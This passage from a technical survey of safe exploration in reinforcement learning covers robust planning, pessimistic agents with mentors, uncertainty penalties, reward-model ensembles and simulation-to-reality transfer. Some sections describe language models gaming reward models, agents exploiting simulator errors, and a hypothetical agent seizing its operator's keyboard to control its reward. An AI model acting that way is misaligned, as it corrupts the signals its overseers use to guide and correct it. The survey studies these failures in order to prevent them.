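This equation is valid only if the set is rectangular, which means that the worst distribution for one state and action does not restrict the worst distribution for another. The extra computation is then modest. Iyengar's robust planner took about twice as long as the ordinary one on problems with 500 states. For general sets, Grand-Clément proves that even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case.

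Rectangularity can also make the agent too pessimistic. Suppose a drone needs 20 minutes to reach a site and 20 minutes to return, and a steady wind of unknown direction adds 5 minutes to one leg and takes 5 minutes off the other. The round trip always takes 40 minutes. A planner with a rectangular set assumes a headwind on both legs, so it plans for 50 minutes and may refuse a trip that the battery could manage. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) keeps some of the links between states, which gives much tighter sets than treating every probability separately, but tighter sets make the planning problem harder to solve.

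*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) raises the related objection that the wind does not depend on the drone's policy, so an agent that plans only for an opponent may be needlessly cautious. Several policies can share the same best worst case but perform differently in ordinary weather. The paper proposes choosing one of these for which no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. This keeps the full worst-case guarantee.

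An agent can also learn which model is correct while it acts. In an example from Grand-Clément, the agent picks one of two actions at every second step. One leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent does not know which. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory tosses a coin every time and has a worst-case return of 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin only the first time and then uses what it has learned has a worst-case return of 4.29. In Kosoy's two worlds the agent starts equally ignorant, but memory does not help because a wrong first choice is permanent.

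### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) objected that robust planning assumes too much knowledge. To know every transition probability approximately, an agent would need to have observed the failures it is supposed to avoid. They designed an idealised agent that does not need this knowledge and can ask a mentor to act for it.

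The agent starts with a countable class of world-models. Each one gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any history, so the environment may change over time and need never return to the same state. The agent gives every world-model ν a prior weight w(ν) and updates it by Bayes' rule:

w(ν | history) ∝ w(ν) × (the probability ν gave to the observations and rewards so far)

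The agent ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. It then finds the policy

π^β = argmax over π of min over ν in the top set of V_ν^π

where V_ν^π is the value of π under ν, again rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A higher β brings more models into the set and makes the agent more pessimistic.

Suppose three models have weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A novel action is worth 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third, where it destroys the agent. A familiar action is worth 0.6 in all three.

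- At β = 0.95, the first model's weight is not enough, but the first two together have 0.97. The novel action is worth at least 0.8 in both, so the agent tries it.
- At β = 0.98, the agent needs all three models. The novel action's worst value is now 0, so the agent takes the familiar one.

The switch comes at β = 0.97, because the total weight has to exceed β. An agent that maximised the average would value the novel action at 0.866 and would keep preferring it until the third model's weight reached about 1/3.

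### When the agent asks

Since a pessimistic agent avoids anything new, it leaves exploration to the mentor. It keeps a second set of weights, over models of how the mentor behaves, and follows these steps before every action:

1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, each in proportion to its weight.
2. It calculates X, the value of acting like that mentor in that world.
3. It calculates Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy.
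4. It draws a random positive number Z, for example between 0 and 2.
5. It hands over to the mentor if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

In the example with β = 0.98, Y is 0.6. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would take the novel action. If it draws the first world-model, X is 0.9, and it asks if Z is below 0.3, which has a 15% chance. If it draws the second, X is 0.8, and the chance that it asks is 10%. If it draws the third, it doesn't ask. Overall, it asks about 14% of the time.

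If the mentor takes the novel action and receives a reward, the third model is wrong and its weight drops to zero. The other two then have weights of about 0.93 and 0.07. The agent must still consider both at β = 0.98, but the novel action is worth at least 0.8 in each, so the agent will take it without help. It would never have tried that action first, and its own experience with the familiar action might not have helped, because a model can agree with the others about everything except what happens after the novel action.

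### Three theorems about pessimism

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment μ is among the world-models, that the mentor's policy is among the mentor-models, and that true rewards never fall below some positive number. They then prove, with probability 1, that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's:

lim inf (V_μ of π^β − V_μ of the mentor's policy) ≥ 0

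They also prove that the probability of asking goes to zero.

The third theorem concerns unprecedented events, meaning anything that has not happened yet in the agent's history. Let E be such an event, and let μ_E be a world-model that matches the true environment until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

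1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of that model. With w(μ_E) = 0.001, a designer who wants to keep the risk below 1% needs β above 0.99999. At β = 0.98 the formula guarantees nothing for this event.

The proof works because no observation made before E can distinguish μ_E from the true model. The ratio of their weights therefore stays the same, and μ_E remains in the top set unless the true model's weight falls very far, which is unlikely. As long as μ_E is in the set, any plan that begins by causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses a plan with a higher worst-case value or, if there is none, asks the mentor.

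This reverses the argument that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep jumping off a ledge. The pessimistic agent avoids the ledge because in some possible world the next jump ends all reward.

The designer does not have to describe the catastrophe E, as long as a program could recognise it from the history within the time and memory limits that define the class of world-models. The theorem therefore covers disasters that nobody listed and ones that people would not notice at once. Unlike Mentee's guarantee, it also covers what the agent does while following its own plan.

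As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever does something the mentor would never do goes to zero, provided a program can recognise such actions within the same limits. But the agent does not just copy the mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent picks heads more than half the time, whatever β is.

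There is an informal argument, but no proof, that the agent would do much better than a mentor in a complex environment. An agent with β = 0.99 should be able to use any pattern that is at least 99% likely to be real, and the argument assumes that people very often miss such patterns.

### Where the guarantees can fail

If the true environment is not in the class, every model in the top set could be wrong in the same way, and the agent would be confident without good reason. Cohen and Hutter address this by using an enormous class, such as all environments that a program with access to random numbers can simulate within certain limits. But no computer could work through the worst cases for such a class. They acknowledge that the agent is practical only when the class is very simple, and hope researchers will find good approximations.

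A large class also leaves most models with little prior weight. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, β has to exceed 0.99999999 to keep the risk below 1%. The agent then has to consider a huge number of strange models, and in some of them even its usual actions may be worthless. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions for an initial period. The weight of the true model should rise during that time, and the weight of μ_E rises with it as long as the mentor doesn't cause E.

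The mentor's own behaviour is a weakness too, because the theorem allows E to happen for the first time when the mentor acts. Suppose the mentor once drives a forklift through a pedestrian area to save time, and nobody is hurt. Rewards continue as usual, so the agent rules out the model in which driving there ends all reward, and it may now take the same shortcut. A careful mentor matters most for rare disasters, because a few successful attempts are weak evidence that an action is safe.

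The performance theorems show that the agent eventually matches the mentor, but Cohen and Hutter could not put a limit on how long that takes or how many questions the agent needs to ask. Plaut and colleagues' algorithms have such limits, but they rely on stronger assumptions about which situations are alike.

### Penalties for unfamiliar states

Researchers have found simpler versions of pessimism for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed log of past actions and cannot try any itself. An agent that plans with a model learned from the log tends to find plans that exploit the model's mistakes. For example, a robot's model might wrongly predict that a movement missing from the log would carry the robot forward at ten times its usual speed.

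*MOReL* (Kidambi and colleagues, 2020) trains several neural networks on the same log to predict the next state. As *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, it then compares the predictions of every pair of networks for a given state and action. If the largest difference exceeds a threshold, the method treats that combination as unknown. In the planning model, an unknown combination leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave, and brings a reward of −κ.

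*MOPO* (2020), by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a gradual penalty instead:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u(s, a) estimates the model's error. Bista stresses that u should measure what the model does not know for lack of data, and not how random the environment is. A well-studied slot machine should have no penalty, however unpredictable its payouts.

Suppose an action has a predicted reward of 2, the threshold for HALT is 0.2, and λ is 10. If the networks disagree by 0.1, MOReL leaves the reward at 2 and MOPO lowers it to 1. If they disagree by 0.3, MOReL sends the agent to HALT, while MOPO gives it a reward of −1 and lets it continue. An agent trained with MOPO can therefore cross a short unfamiliar stretch if there is enough reward beyond it.

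The value of HALT should be chosen as carefully as the value of any other early end to an episode. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar artificial state with a reward of 0, which deters an agent whose rewards are positive. Without a further penalty, though, an agent that loses points at every step would seek out unfamiliar states to end the episode, just as the hurrying robot scored best by crashing.

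Yu and colleagues proved that MOPO's policy does about as well as the best policy that stays where the model's error is small, as long as u never underestimates the error. The agent can therefore do more than copy the log. In one test, MOPO used logs of a simulated two-legged robot running to learn how to make it jump as it ran. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted the penalty for training policies that run on real robots.

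The condition on u is hard to meet in practice. Networks trained on the same log can make the same mistake, and where they agree, there is no penalty. The penalty also has the opposite sign from the bonus that optimistic agents such as R-max give themselves for unfamiliar actions. It suits an agent that cannot collect more data, but it would keep an agent that can from ever finding out whether an unfamiliar action was safe.

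### One safety limit for many models

An agent can get around this conflict by being pessimistic about safety and curious about everything else. Vignola and colleagues built such an agent in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It draws M models that are consistent with what it knows and accepts a policy π only if the expected cost is low enough in all of them:

J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every m from 1 to M

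Here f_m is one of the sampled models, d is the safety budget, and Δ is a margin for the difference between the true environment and the nearest sample. Among the policies that pass, the agent considers only those that lead through states where its total uncertainty is above a set level, and picks the one with the highest reward under its average model. The uncertainty requirement has no effect if the most rewarding safe policy already meets it. If no safe policy can meet it, every safe policy is already well understood and the agent stops exploring.

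The guarantee holds when the agent models its environment with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives a range of plausible values for every prediction. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the truth, and a policy that is safe in all of them is safe in that one. But the number required grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. The formula is

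M ≥ log δ / log(1 − e^(−kn))

where n is the number of quantities, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and k depends on how complicated the environment is and how close the nearest sample has to be. For k = 5 and δ = 0.05, the agent needs about 66,000 samples if n = 2 and 1.5 billion if n = 4.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the agent stayed within its budget in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the budget on both tasks. The two versions differ in their pessimism, so the result supports the method, even though 30 samples are far too few for the theorem to apply.

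They also tried it on a remote-controlled race car driving around a pile of tyres, with new commands 60 times a second. Gaussian processes are too slow for this task, so they used five neural networks, which have no such guarantee. They limited the energy the car could lose in collisions, but allowed light contact. The car first learned from 25,000 recorded steps of a safe but mediocre policy, then practised for 75 episodes. Averaged over three runs, it improved on the original policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used the networks' average lost more energy in collisions.

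The agent again stayed within its limits in five simulated benchmark tasks with 25 runs each. Vignola and colleagues allowed the policy that collected the initial data for these tasks to be unsafe. In a real application, that policy could cause the accidents the method is meant to prevent.

Using more networks widened the cart-pole agent's safety margin and slightly reduced its reward, much as a higher β makes Cohen and Hutter's agent more cautious. In both methods, the designer decides how many models a policy must satisfy. Another approach trains one policy across many randomised simulators, but it usually aims for good average results rather than a limit that holds in every simulator.

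### Rewards that are right only in familiar places

All these methods assume the agent knows what to maximise. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, for instance, that MOReL and MOPO take the reward function as given. A designer who overlooked a danger may have left it out of the reward as well.

Grand-Clément considers uncertain rewards somewhat easier to handle mathematically than uncertain transitions. If each reward can vary independently within a range, the worst case is the bottom of every range, and the agent can plan with those values as usual. The ranges are hard to know, however, because the agent eventually sees when its model predicts the wrong next state, but if the designer's formula gives the wrong reward, every measurement the agent makes will still match the formula.

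Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treated the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. They assumed that designers test a reward in some training environment and tend to choose one that produces good behaviour there:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k × true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

A larger k means a more reliable designer. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards could have led the designer to write the given reward. It then samples some of those rewards and picks the plan with the best worst case across the sample.

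Their main example was a robot crossing a grid of grass and dirt paths to reach a target. The designer had never thought of lava, and the training maps had none. The written reward therefore gave no useful information about lava, which could be anything from very good to very bad under the true reward.

Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 points and each step on ordinary ground loses 1. A shortcut has two steps on ordinary ground and two on lava, and a detour has eight steps on ordinary ground. An agent that takes the written reward literally gives lava a value of 0, so the shortcut is worth 8 points and the detour 2. Now suppose an agent plans for the worst case over a sample of possible rewards, and in one of them each step on lava loses 5 points. The shortcut is then worth −2 in the worst case, so this agent takes the detour.

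In simulations, agents that reasoned this way went onto lava far less often than agents that followed the written reward. They avoided it without any example of lava doing harm, as an agent exploring a dangerous place must. But the agent would avoid gold for the same reason if the designer had never mentioned gold. The method also has to measure rewards relative to some chosen familiar behaviour, because adding a constant to one candidate reward function can leave its best plan unchanged while changing which candidate looks worst.

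Cohen and Hutter describe a similar benefit for an agent whose operator types in its reward at a keyboard. The reward could be whatever number somebody types, according to one world-model, or how satisfied the operator is, according to another. An ordinary agent might take over the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would value taking over the keyboard at no more than its value under the second model, which would presumably be low because the operator would not be satisfied. They call this argument informal and do not claim that it settles the matter.

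### Several reward models for one language model

The same problem arises when developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. After enough training, it can find answers the reward model overrates, so its score keeps rising while its answers get worse.

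One remedy is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. Suppose five models score one answer at 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6, and another at 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2. The second answer has the higher average, 7.6 against 6.8, but its lowest score is 2, while the first answer's is 6. A milder version subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiplier of 0.5, the first answer gets 6.7 and the second gets 3.7.

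Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both versions in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgment, and in some tests they reversed a quarter of the preferences in the training data. When the language model wrote many answers and kept the one with the best score, pessimistic scoring almost eliminated the decline in quality and improved the result by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, pessimistic scoring always reduced the decline, and it prevented the decline when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

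Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* They found that reward models often share errors, especially if they started from the same pretrained network. Reward models built from separately pretrained networks made a better ensemble, but the language model still found answers that every reward model overrated. Taking the lowest of five scores does not help when all five are too high, just as Cohen and Hutter's agent is not protected when every model in its top set is wrong.

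More recent work applies pessimism to a single reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Audrey Huang, Block and colleagues proved that picking the top-scoring answer can give worse results when there are too many candidates, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates. Their alternative limits how strongly a high score can favour an answer the original language model would rarely write, and its guaranteed quality does not fall as the number of candidates grows. The guarantee still depends on the reward model's accuracy on answers the original model normally gives.

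## Moving exploration into simulation

A pessimistic agent avoids anything it does not understand, so someone else has to explore for it. In a simulator, the agent can explore for itself, because resets are easy and accidents do no harm. Once it learns what leads to accidents, it can avoid them in the real world. It can also practise much faster. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe a four-legged robot that learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes because thousands of simulated copies practised at once.

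An agent trained in a simulator learns only what is dangerous there. Differences between the simulator and the real environment, known as the simulation gap, can cause a policy that never fails in simulation to fail on its first real attempt.

### Braking on the wrong road

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle at 10 m/s. Under full braking, it needs a distance of

v² / (2μg)

to stop, where v is its speed, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is 9.81 m/s². In a simulator with a friction of 0.8, that comes to 6.4 m. After enough simulated crashes, the agent learns to brake 7 m before the obstacle, which leaves a small margin.

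The real road has a friction coefficient of 0.5, so the car needs 10.2 m to stop. The agent starts braking 7 m from the obstacle and hits it at 5.6 m/s. More practice in the same simulator would not have helped, because braking at 7 m always stops the car in time there.

If the designer trains the agent in many simulators, with frictions from 0.4 to 0.8, and requires it to stop in time in all of them, it has to start braking 12.7 m from the obstacle, which is safe on the real road. On a road with a friction of 0.8, though, a car that spreads its braking over the whole 12.7 m takes about 0.6 seconds longer to reach the obstacle than one that brakes as late as possible.

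### From the simulator to the machine

A designer who wants to use simulation for safe exploration has to go through several steps:

1. Build a simulator from the laws of physics, or train a neural network to predict what happens next from recordings.
2. Decide which features should vary, such as friction, mass and delays, and choose a range for each.
3. Train the agent, with penalties or a safety budget that reflect what an accident would cost in the real world.
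4. Estimate the simulation gap from real data, and correct the simulator if the gap is too large.
5. Transfer the policy to the real machine without its random exploration, at first at low speed.
6. Decide how much the agent should go on learning there.

In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe a similar procedure, but they adjust the simulator after testing the policy on the real robot. If a failed test could hurt somebody, the designer should look for large errors before the policy controls anything.

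One of the measures they describe, offline replay error, needs only a log from the real machine. The designer feeds the recorded actions to the simulator and compares the resulting states over T time steps:

E = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²

In one second of full braking, the real car travels 7.55 m on the road with a friction of 0.5, and the simulated car travels 6.08 m with a friction of 0.8, so the error is obvious. But a log of gentle braking might not show it, because both cars would slow down in the same way until the tyres started to slip.

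Another measure is the correlation between several policies' scores in the simulator and their scores in the real world. A high correlation helps in choosing the best policy, but it does not show that any policy is safe. Suppose three policies crash on 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of simulated trips, and on 1%, 2% and 3% of real ones. The correlation is 1, although the simulator understates every crash rate by a factor of ten.

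### Averaging over simulators

Domain randomisation means training an agent across many varied simulators. He and Xu trace its visual form to work by Tobin and colleagues in 2017. The 2017 program learned only from artificial images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, but it could locate real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Other researchers then varied masses, friction and delays. In 2019, OpenAI widened the ranges of variation in its simulators as the policy improved, and the resulting policy used a robot hand to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube.

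Domain randomisation usually maximises the average return over the simulators. Suppose training draws friction uniformly between 0.4 and 0.8, and the agent loses 1 point for every metre of braking distance beyond 6.4 m and 10 points for a crash. Its average return is then highest if it brakes at 11.3 m, which leads to a crash in 13% of the simulators. A real car that drives the same road every trip may face a very different risk. If the friction on that road is 0.42, the car needs 12.1 m to stop and crashes every time.

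Worst-case methods are meant to prevent this. He and Xu describe EPOpt, which optimises CVaR over a set of simulators, and another method that trains an opponent to push the agent off balance. In the braking example, with the penalty still at 10 points, an agent that optimises for the worst tenth of the simulators brakes at 12.7 m. An agent that optimises the average would brake there too if the penalty were above 12.7 points, so a designer who sets the crash penalty correctly has less need for a cautious criterion. He and Xu consider such caution useful when the target is unknown and failure is serious, but think it needlessly reduces performance otherwise.

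An agent can avoid some of that waste by identifying which world it is in. In rapid motor adaptation, another method in the survey, a network infers properties of the surroundings from the robot's recent movements. With this method, a real four-legged robot adjusted to new conditions within a fraction of a second. This works if a mistake in the first moments is harmless, but the car would have to notice the slippery road before it needed to stop.

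### Measuring before randomising

A few measurements on the real machine can help more than a wide range of simulators. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested this on a pendulum with unknown mass and length. A second simulator, the target, stood in for the real pendulum. Its mass was 2.0 and its length 1.5, while the initial guess was 1.0 for both. In each measurement run, they applied random forces to the target, then chose the mass and length that best explained its movements. The table gives the average return on the target over ten training runs. All the returns are negative, so closer to zero is better.

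| Measurement runs | Simulators used in training | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial guess only | −771 |
| 0 | All plausible masses and lengths | −749 |
| 5 | Estimated values only | about −420 |
| 10 | Estimated values only | −344 |
| 50 | Estimated values only | −337 |

Ten runs closed almost the whole gap. Training on the full range of values did not close it, even though the range included the true ones, because a policy that has to handle every plausible pendulum is mediocre on each one. Once there was any data, varying the simulators around the estimate made the results worse.

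Rizvi and Tomar point out that their test was easy because it had only two unknown quantities and the simulator was otherwise exact. They expect randomisation to be more useful when the simulator's physics is wrong. The estimates also remained poor. After 50 runs, their average error was 0.64, down from 1.12 for the initial guess. This did little harm to the average return, but an error of that size could matter a great deal for a safety limit. The car in the braking example should therefore measure the friction first and then plan for the worst value consistent with the measurements.

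### A penalty for disagreement between simulators

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to a safety budget when an agent moves from simulation to a real robot. It gives a small example in which averaging over simulators fails. In one version, the most rewarding action causes harm with a probability of 60% in every simulator, which is exactly what the budget allows, but 70% in the real world. The agent takes the action and exceeds its budget however the designer weights the simulators, because they all underestimate the risk by the same amount.

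They proved that the real cost of a policy is at most

simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average model error

where the model error is the distance between the simulator's prediction of the next state and what really happens, and L is the most that the future cost can change when the state shifts by one unit. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and an average error of 0.01, the second term is 0.99. An agent with a budget of 2 therefore has to keep its simulated cost to about 1.

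The designer does not know the model error in advance, so SPiDR estimates it from the disagreement between simulators:

1. It draws a set of simulators with random settings and runs the current policy in each.
2. At every step, it gives the same state and action to several more simulators and calculates v, the variance of the next states they predict.
3. It replaces the cost c of that step with c + λv.
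4. A standard algorithm for constrained problems then maximises the average reward while keeping the average of the new costs within the budget.

SPiDR's penalty resembles MOPO's penalty for unfamiliar states, but SPiDR adds it to the cost and leaves the reward unchanged. With λ = 45, which worked on one of the real robots, a variance of 0.02 adds 0.9 to the cost of a step.

As and colleagues tried the method on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The car had to reach a goal among obstacles, and each collision incurred a cost that rose with the car's speed. The Go1 had to walk at a commanded speed and in a commanded direction, and it incurred a cost of 1 for every step in which a joint came too close to its limit. The researchers trained all policies only in simulation, then tested them in five real trials for the car and ten for the Go1.

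Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin on both real robots, while SPiDR's policies stayed within them on both. On the Go1, SPiDR's policies followed commands about as well as the ordinary ones. On the car they did better, because the ordinary policies often drove past the goal. A robust method that trains in a single simulator completed only 12% of the Go1 trials without a fall, while SPiDR completed all of them, though some of that difference may come from SPiDR's use of varied simulators.

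Two simpler remedies failed. In a simulated version of the car task, widening the range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make ordinary domain randomisation safe. On the real car, training with a budget of zero reduced the harm, but not enough. The algorithm could not find a policy that met such a strict budget, and a uniform safety margin restricts the agent equally where the simulator is accurate and where it is not.

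The weak point is the choice of λ. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value on the real robot and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first trial is safe only if that value is large enough, and choosing it takes some knowledge of how accurate the simulator is. The guarantee also assumes that the future cost changes smoothly with the state. L would have to be enormous for a car that stops either just short of a pedestrian or just too late.

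### Practising inside a learned model

For some tasks, learning a simulator from recordings is easier than writing one. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) takes this approach for the video game Minecraft. Its agent, Dreamer 4, had to find diamonds, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An earlier Dreamer agent, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had learned to do this over 100 million steps in the live game, but Dreamer 4 could not interact with the game while it was learning.

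A neural network learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play to predict the next video frames after any action. The agent then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards. Finally, it improved its policy by reinforcement learning on sequences that the network generated.

In tests, the agent played 1,000 one-hour games in worlds it had never seen. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. A large pretrained vision-language model trained to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The practice in imagination helped most with the hardest steps.

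A person tested the model itself by attempting 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. However, the model takes only the last 9.6 seconds into account, so a pit that the agent passed ten seconds ago may be gone when it turns round. Items in the player's inventory also sometimes change.

Hafner and colleagues took two precautions against an overoptimistic model. During practice, a penalty kept the agent's behaviour close to the recorded players' behaviour. They also trained the model on a random sample of all the recordings, although the agent imitated only recordings in which players achieved something. A model trained only on successful players might have predicted that every bridge over lava is safe to cross.

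Recordings of a game can contain any number of deaths, but a log from a well-run factory contains few accidents, so a model trained on the log may predict normal operation just before the worst accidents.

### Dangers that the simulator leaves out

No range of friction values can make up for a mechanism missing from the simulator. If the real brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 3 m before it slows down, so it needs 13.2 m to stop on the road with a friction of 0.5. The agent that brakes at 12.7 m crashes, even though the true friction was within its training range.

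Aljalbout and colleagues list many effects that simulators simplify or omit, including flexible parts, wear, heat and lost messages. Most simulators also omit the battery, whose voltage drops under heavy load and weakens the motors when the robot may need force most. SPiDR's penalty may not help with such omissions. If the simulators always give the same result for the same action and all of them omit the effect, their predictions match and v is zero.

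One remedy is to learn the missing part from measurements. He and Xu report that randomisation alone was not enough for one four-legged robot, whose designers first had to improve the simulation of its motors. In another project, a neural network trained on data from the real motors replaced the motor formula in the simulator, and the policies then worked on the robot without further training. A similar network can learn a correction for the whole simulator. But it learns only from recorded data, so it may be wrong about dangerous situations.

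Aljalbout and colleagues also suggest starting with slow movements, which are less sensitive to errors in the simulator. For example, the car with slow brakes needs 5.7 m to stop from 5 m/s, but 20 m from 10 m/s, on a road with a friction of 0.3, which is outside its training range.

### Agents that exploit the simulator's mistakes

Some errors in a simulator make a bad policy look good, and an agent that searches for high returns is likely to find them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise definition. Two models are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ for which

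J_sim(π) > J_sim(π′) and J_real(π) < J_real(π′)

where J is the average return. The two braking policies fit this definition. In the simulator with a friction of 0.8, braking at 7 m scores better than braking at 11 m, because both are safe and the first is faster. On the road with a friction of 0.5, it scores worse.

The paper proves that such a pair exists for almost any imperfect model if the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and those in which every policy has the same value. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies does not guarantee safety. However, the theorem only shows that some pair is in the wrong order. The agent may never choose the worse policy, and the difference between the two may be tiny. For a looser definition with a tolerance ε, the paper derives a planning horizon within which exploitation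 cannot happen.

Short plans seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that plans only a few steps ahead and replans after every step. When it had to swing up a two-part pendulum, its predicted returns were close to the real ones, though this was only one task.

Uncertainty penalties also reduce exploitation. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested several strengths of MOPO's penalty on a simulated four-legged robot. Without a penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward but visited more states where the model was uncertain. A stronger penalty lowered the imagined reward and brought it closer to what the policy earned outside the model. Purely random errors in the reward are less of a problem. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) showed that, for a basic policy-gradient method, errors that average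 to zero make learning noisier but do not push the policy in a wrong direction.

Another remedy is to keep updating the simulator. A fixed simulator fails most often in states that only a changed policy visits, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). World-VLA-Loop therefore trains the simulator on what happens when the changed policy acts. The problem also arises outside robotics. According to *VideoResearchAgent* (2026), agents that practise with simulated search results can learn shortcuts that fail on the live web, and randomising the results is meant to prevent this.

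### People who are hard to simulate

Simulated people usually follow fixed paths and react to robots in a few simple ways. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit this. For example, if simulated pedestrians always step back when a vehicle approaches, the agent earns the most reward by not slowing down for them. It would learn to rely on pedestrians stepping back, which a child or someone looking at a phone might not do.

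A designer could vary pedestrians' behaviour in the same way as friction, including some who freeze, turn back or fail to notice the vehicle. But no equation describes how pedestrians behave, so it is harder to know whether the range is wide enough. The alternative is to assume the worst and predict as little as possible. If a person may step out 5 m ahead at any moment and the friction coefficient is at least 0.4, a car whose brakes respond instantly must stay below 6.3 m/s to be sure of stopping in time. This limit holds however people behave at greater distances, but it would make the car very slow on roads where people hardly ever step out.

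### Recklessness learned where crashes are free

An agent may learn to take risks in a simulator because accidents there do no real damage. If a crash only ends the episode, the agent loses the reward it would have earned afterward. Discounting keeps that loss small, so the agent may risk a crash for a minor gain. It would make the same choice with a real machine, where a crash could injure someone. The remedy is to penalize a simulated crash as heavily as a real one, even though the simulator is easy to restart.

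A policy learned with Q-learning, like the one that follows the edge of the cliff, is safe only if the agent stops exploring at random after the transfer. A designer who expects random exploration to continue should use a method that accounts for it, such as Sarsa.

A policy can also learn bad habits from the way simulated episodes begin and end. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators often place objects in exact positions that no real reset could achieve. Real robots also have safeguards that simulations lack, such as virtual walls that stop them from leaving an area, and a policy trained without these may not react properly to them. Simulating the safeguards and starting episodes from states the real robot can reach would remove both differences.

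### What the agent still has to try for real

Simulation can replace most real practice for some tasks. He and Xu describe a grasping robot that learned from simulated images and succeeded in 70% of its first real attempts. After 5,000 real grasps, it succeeded in 91%, about as often as a system that had learned from 580,000 real grasps. The robot still needed some real practice to reach that rate, which is acceptable when a failure means a dropped object.

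Some trials on the real machine take place before the policy is ready. Rizvi and Tomar's ten measurement runs used random forces, which they acknowledge would be risky on real hardware. They expect better-chosen tests to need fewer runs. A designer can also cap the forces, but will then learn less about how the machine behaves near its limits.

Barrington adds that agents should keep learning after deployment, and that the designer then has less control over what they learn from. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for instance, learned to make racist remarks from its users. He recommends absolute bans on extremely harmful actions for this stage as well. A ban does not depend on how well the simulator predicts an action's consequences, as long as the agent can recognise the action.

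When something can't be explored in simulation, the designer has to decide which real trials are worth the risk. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) proposes keeping the deployed policy away from states where the model is unreliable and using separate trials to improve the model. Those trials may take the agent into states where nobody can yet predict what will happen, so it needs to be able to return from them.

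## Keeping real-world exploration recoverable

Exploration is recoverable if the agent, or something that can take over from it, can always return to safe operation. To enforce this, a designer can have a program check each action before the agent takes it. The program needs an estimate of where the action leads and a plan for returning to safe operation from there.

### A backup policy for a gas turbine

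Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out such a check for industrial plants, which often already have a controller that is safe but not very efficient. They defined how dangerous a situation is as follows:

- A transition is fatal if its reward falls below a set threshold.
- A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow.
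- A state is critical if the agent can still get to safety, but at least one of its actions could be fatal or lead to a supercritical state.
- All other states are safe.

A supercritical state can look harmless. Hans and colleagues tested their method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine, which produces more power with more fuel but then starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage it. At each step, the agent can raise or lower the fuel f by 0.05 or leave it alone. The humming h then changes to

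h ← max(2fh, f/5)

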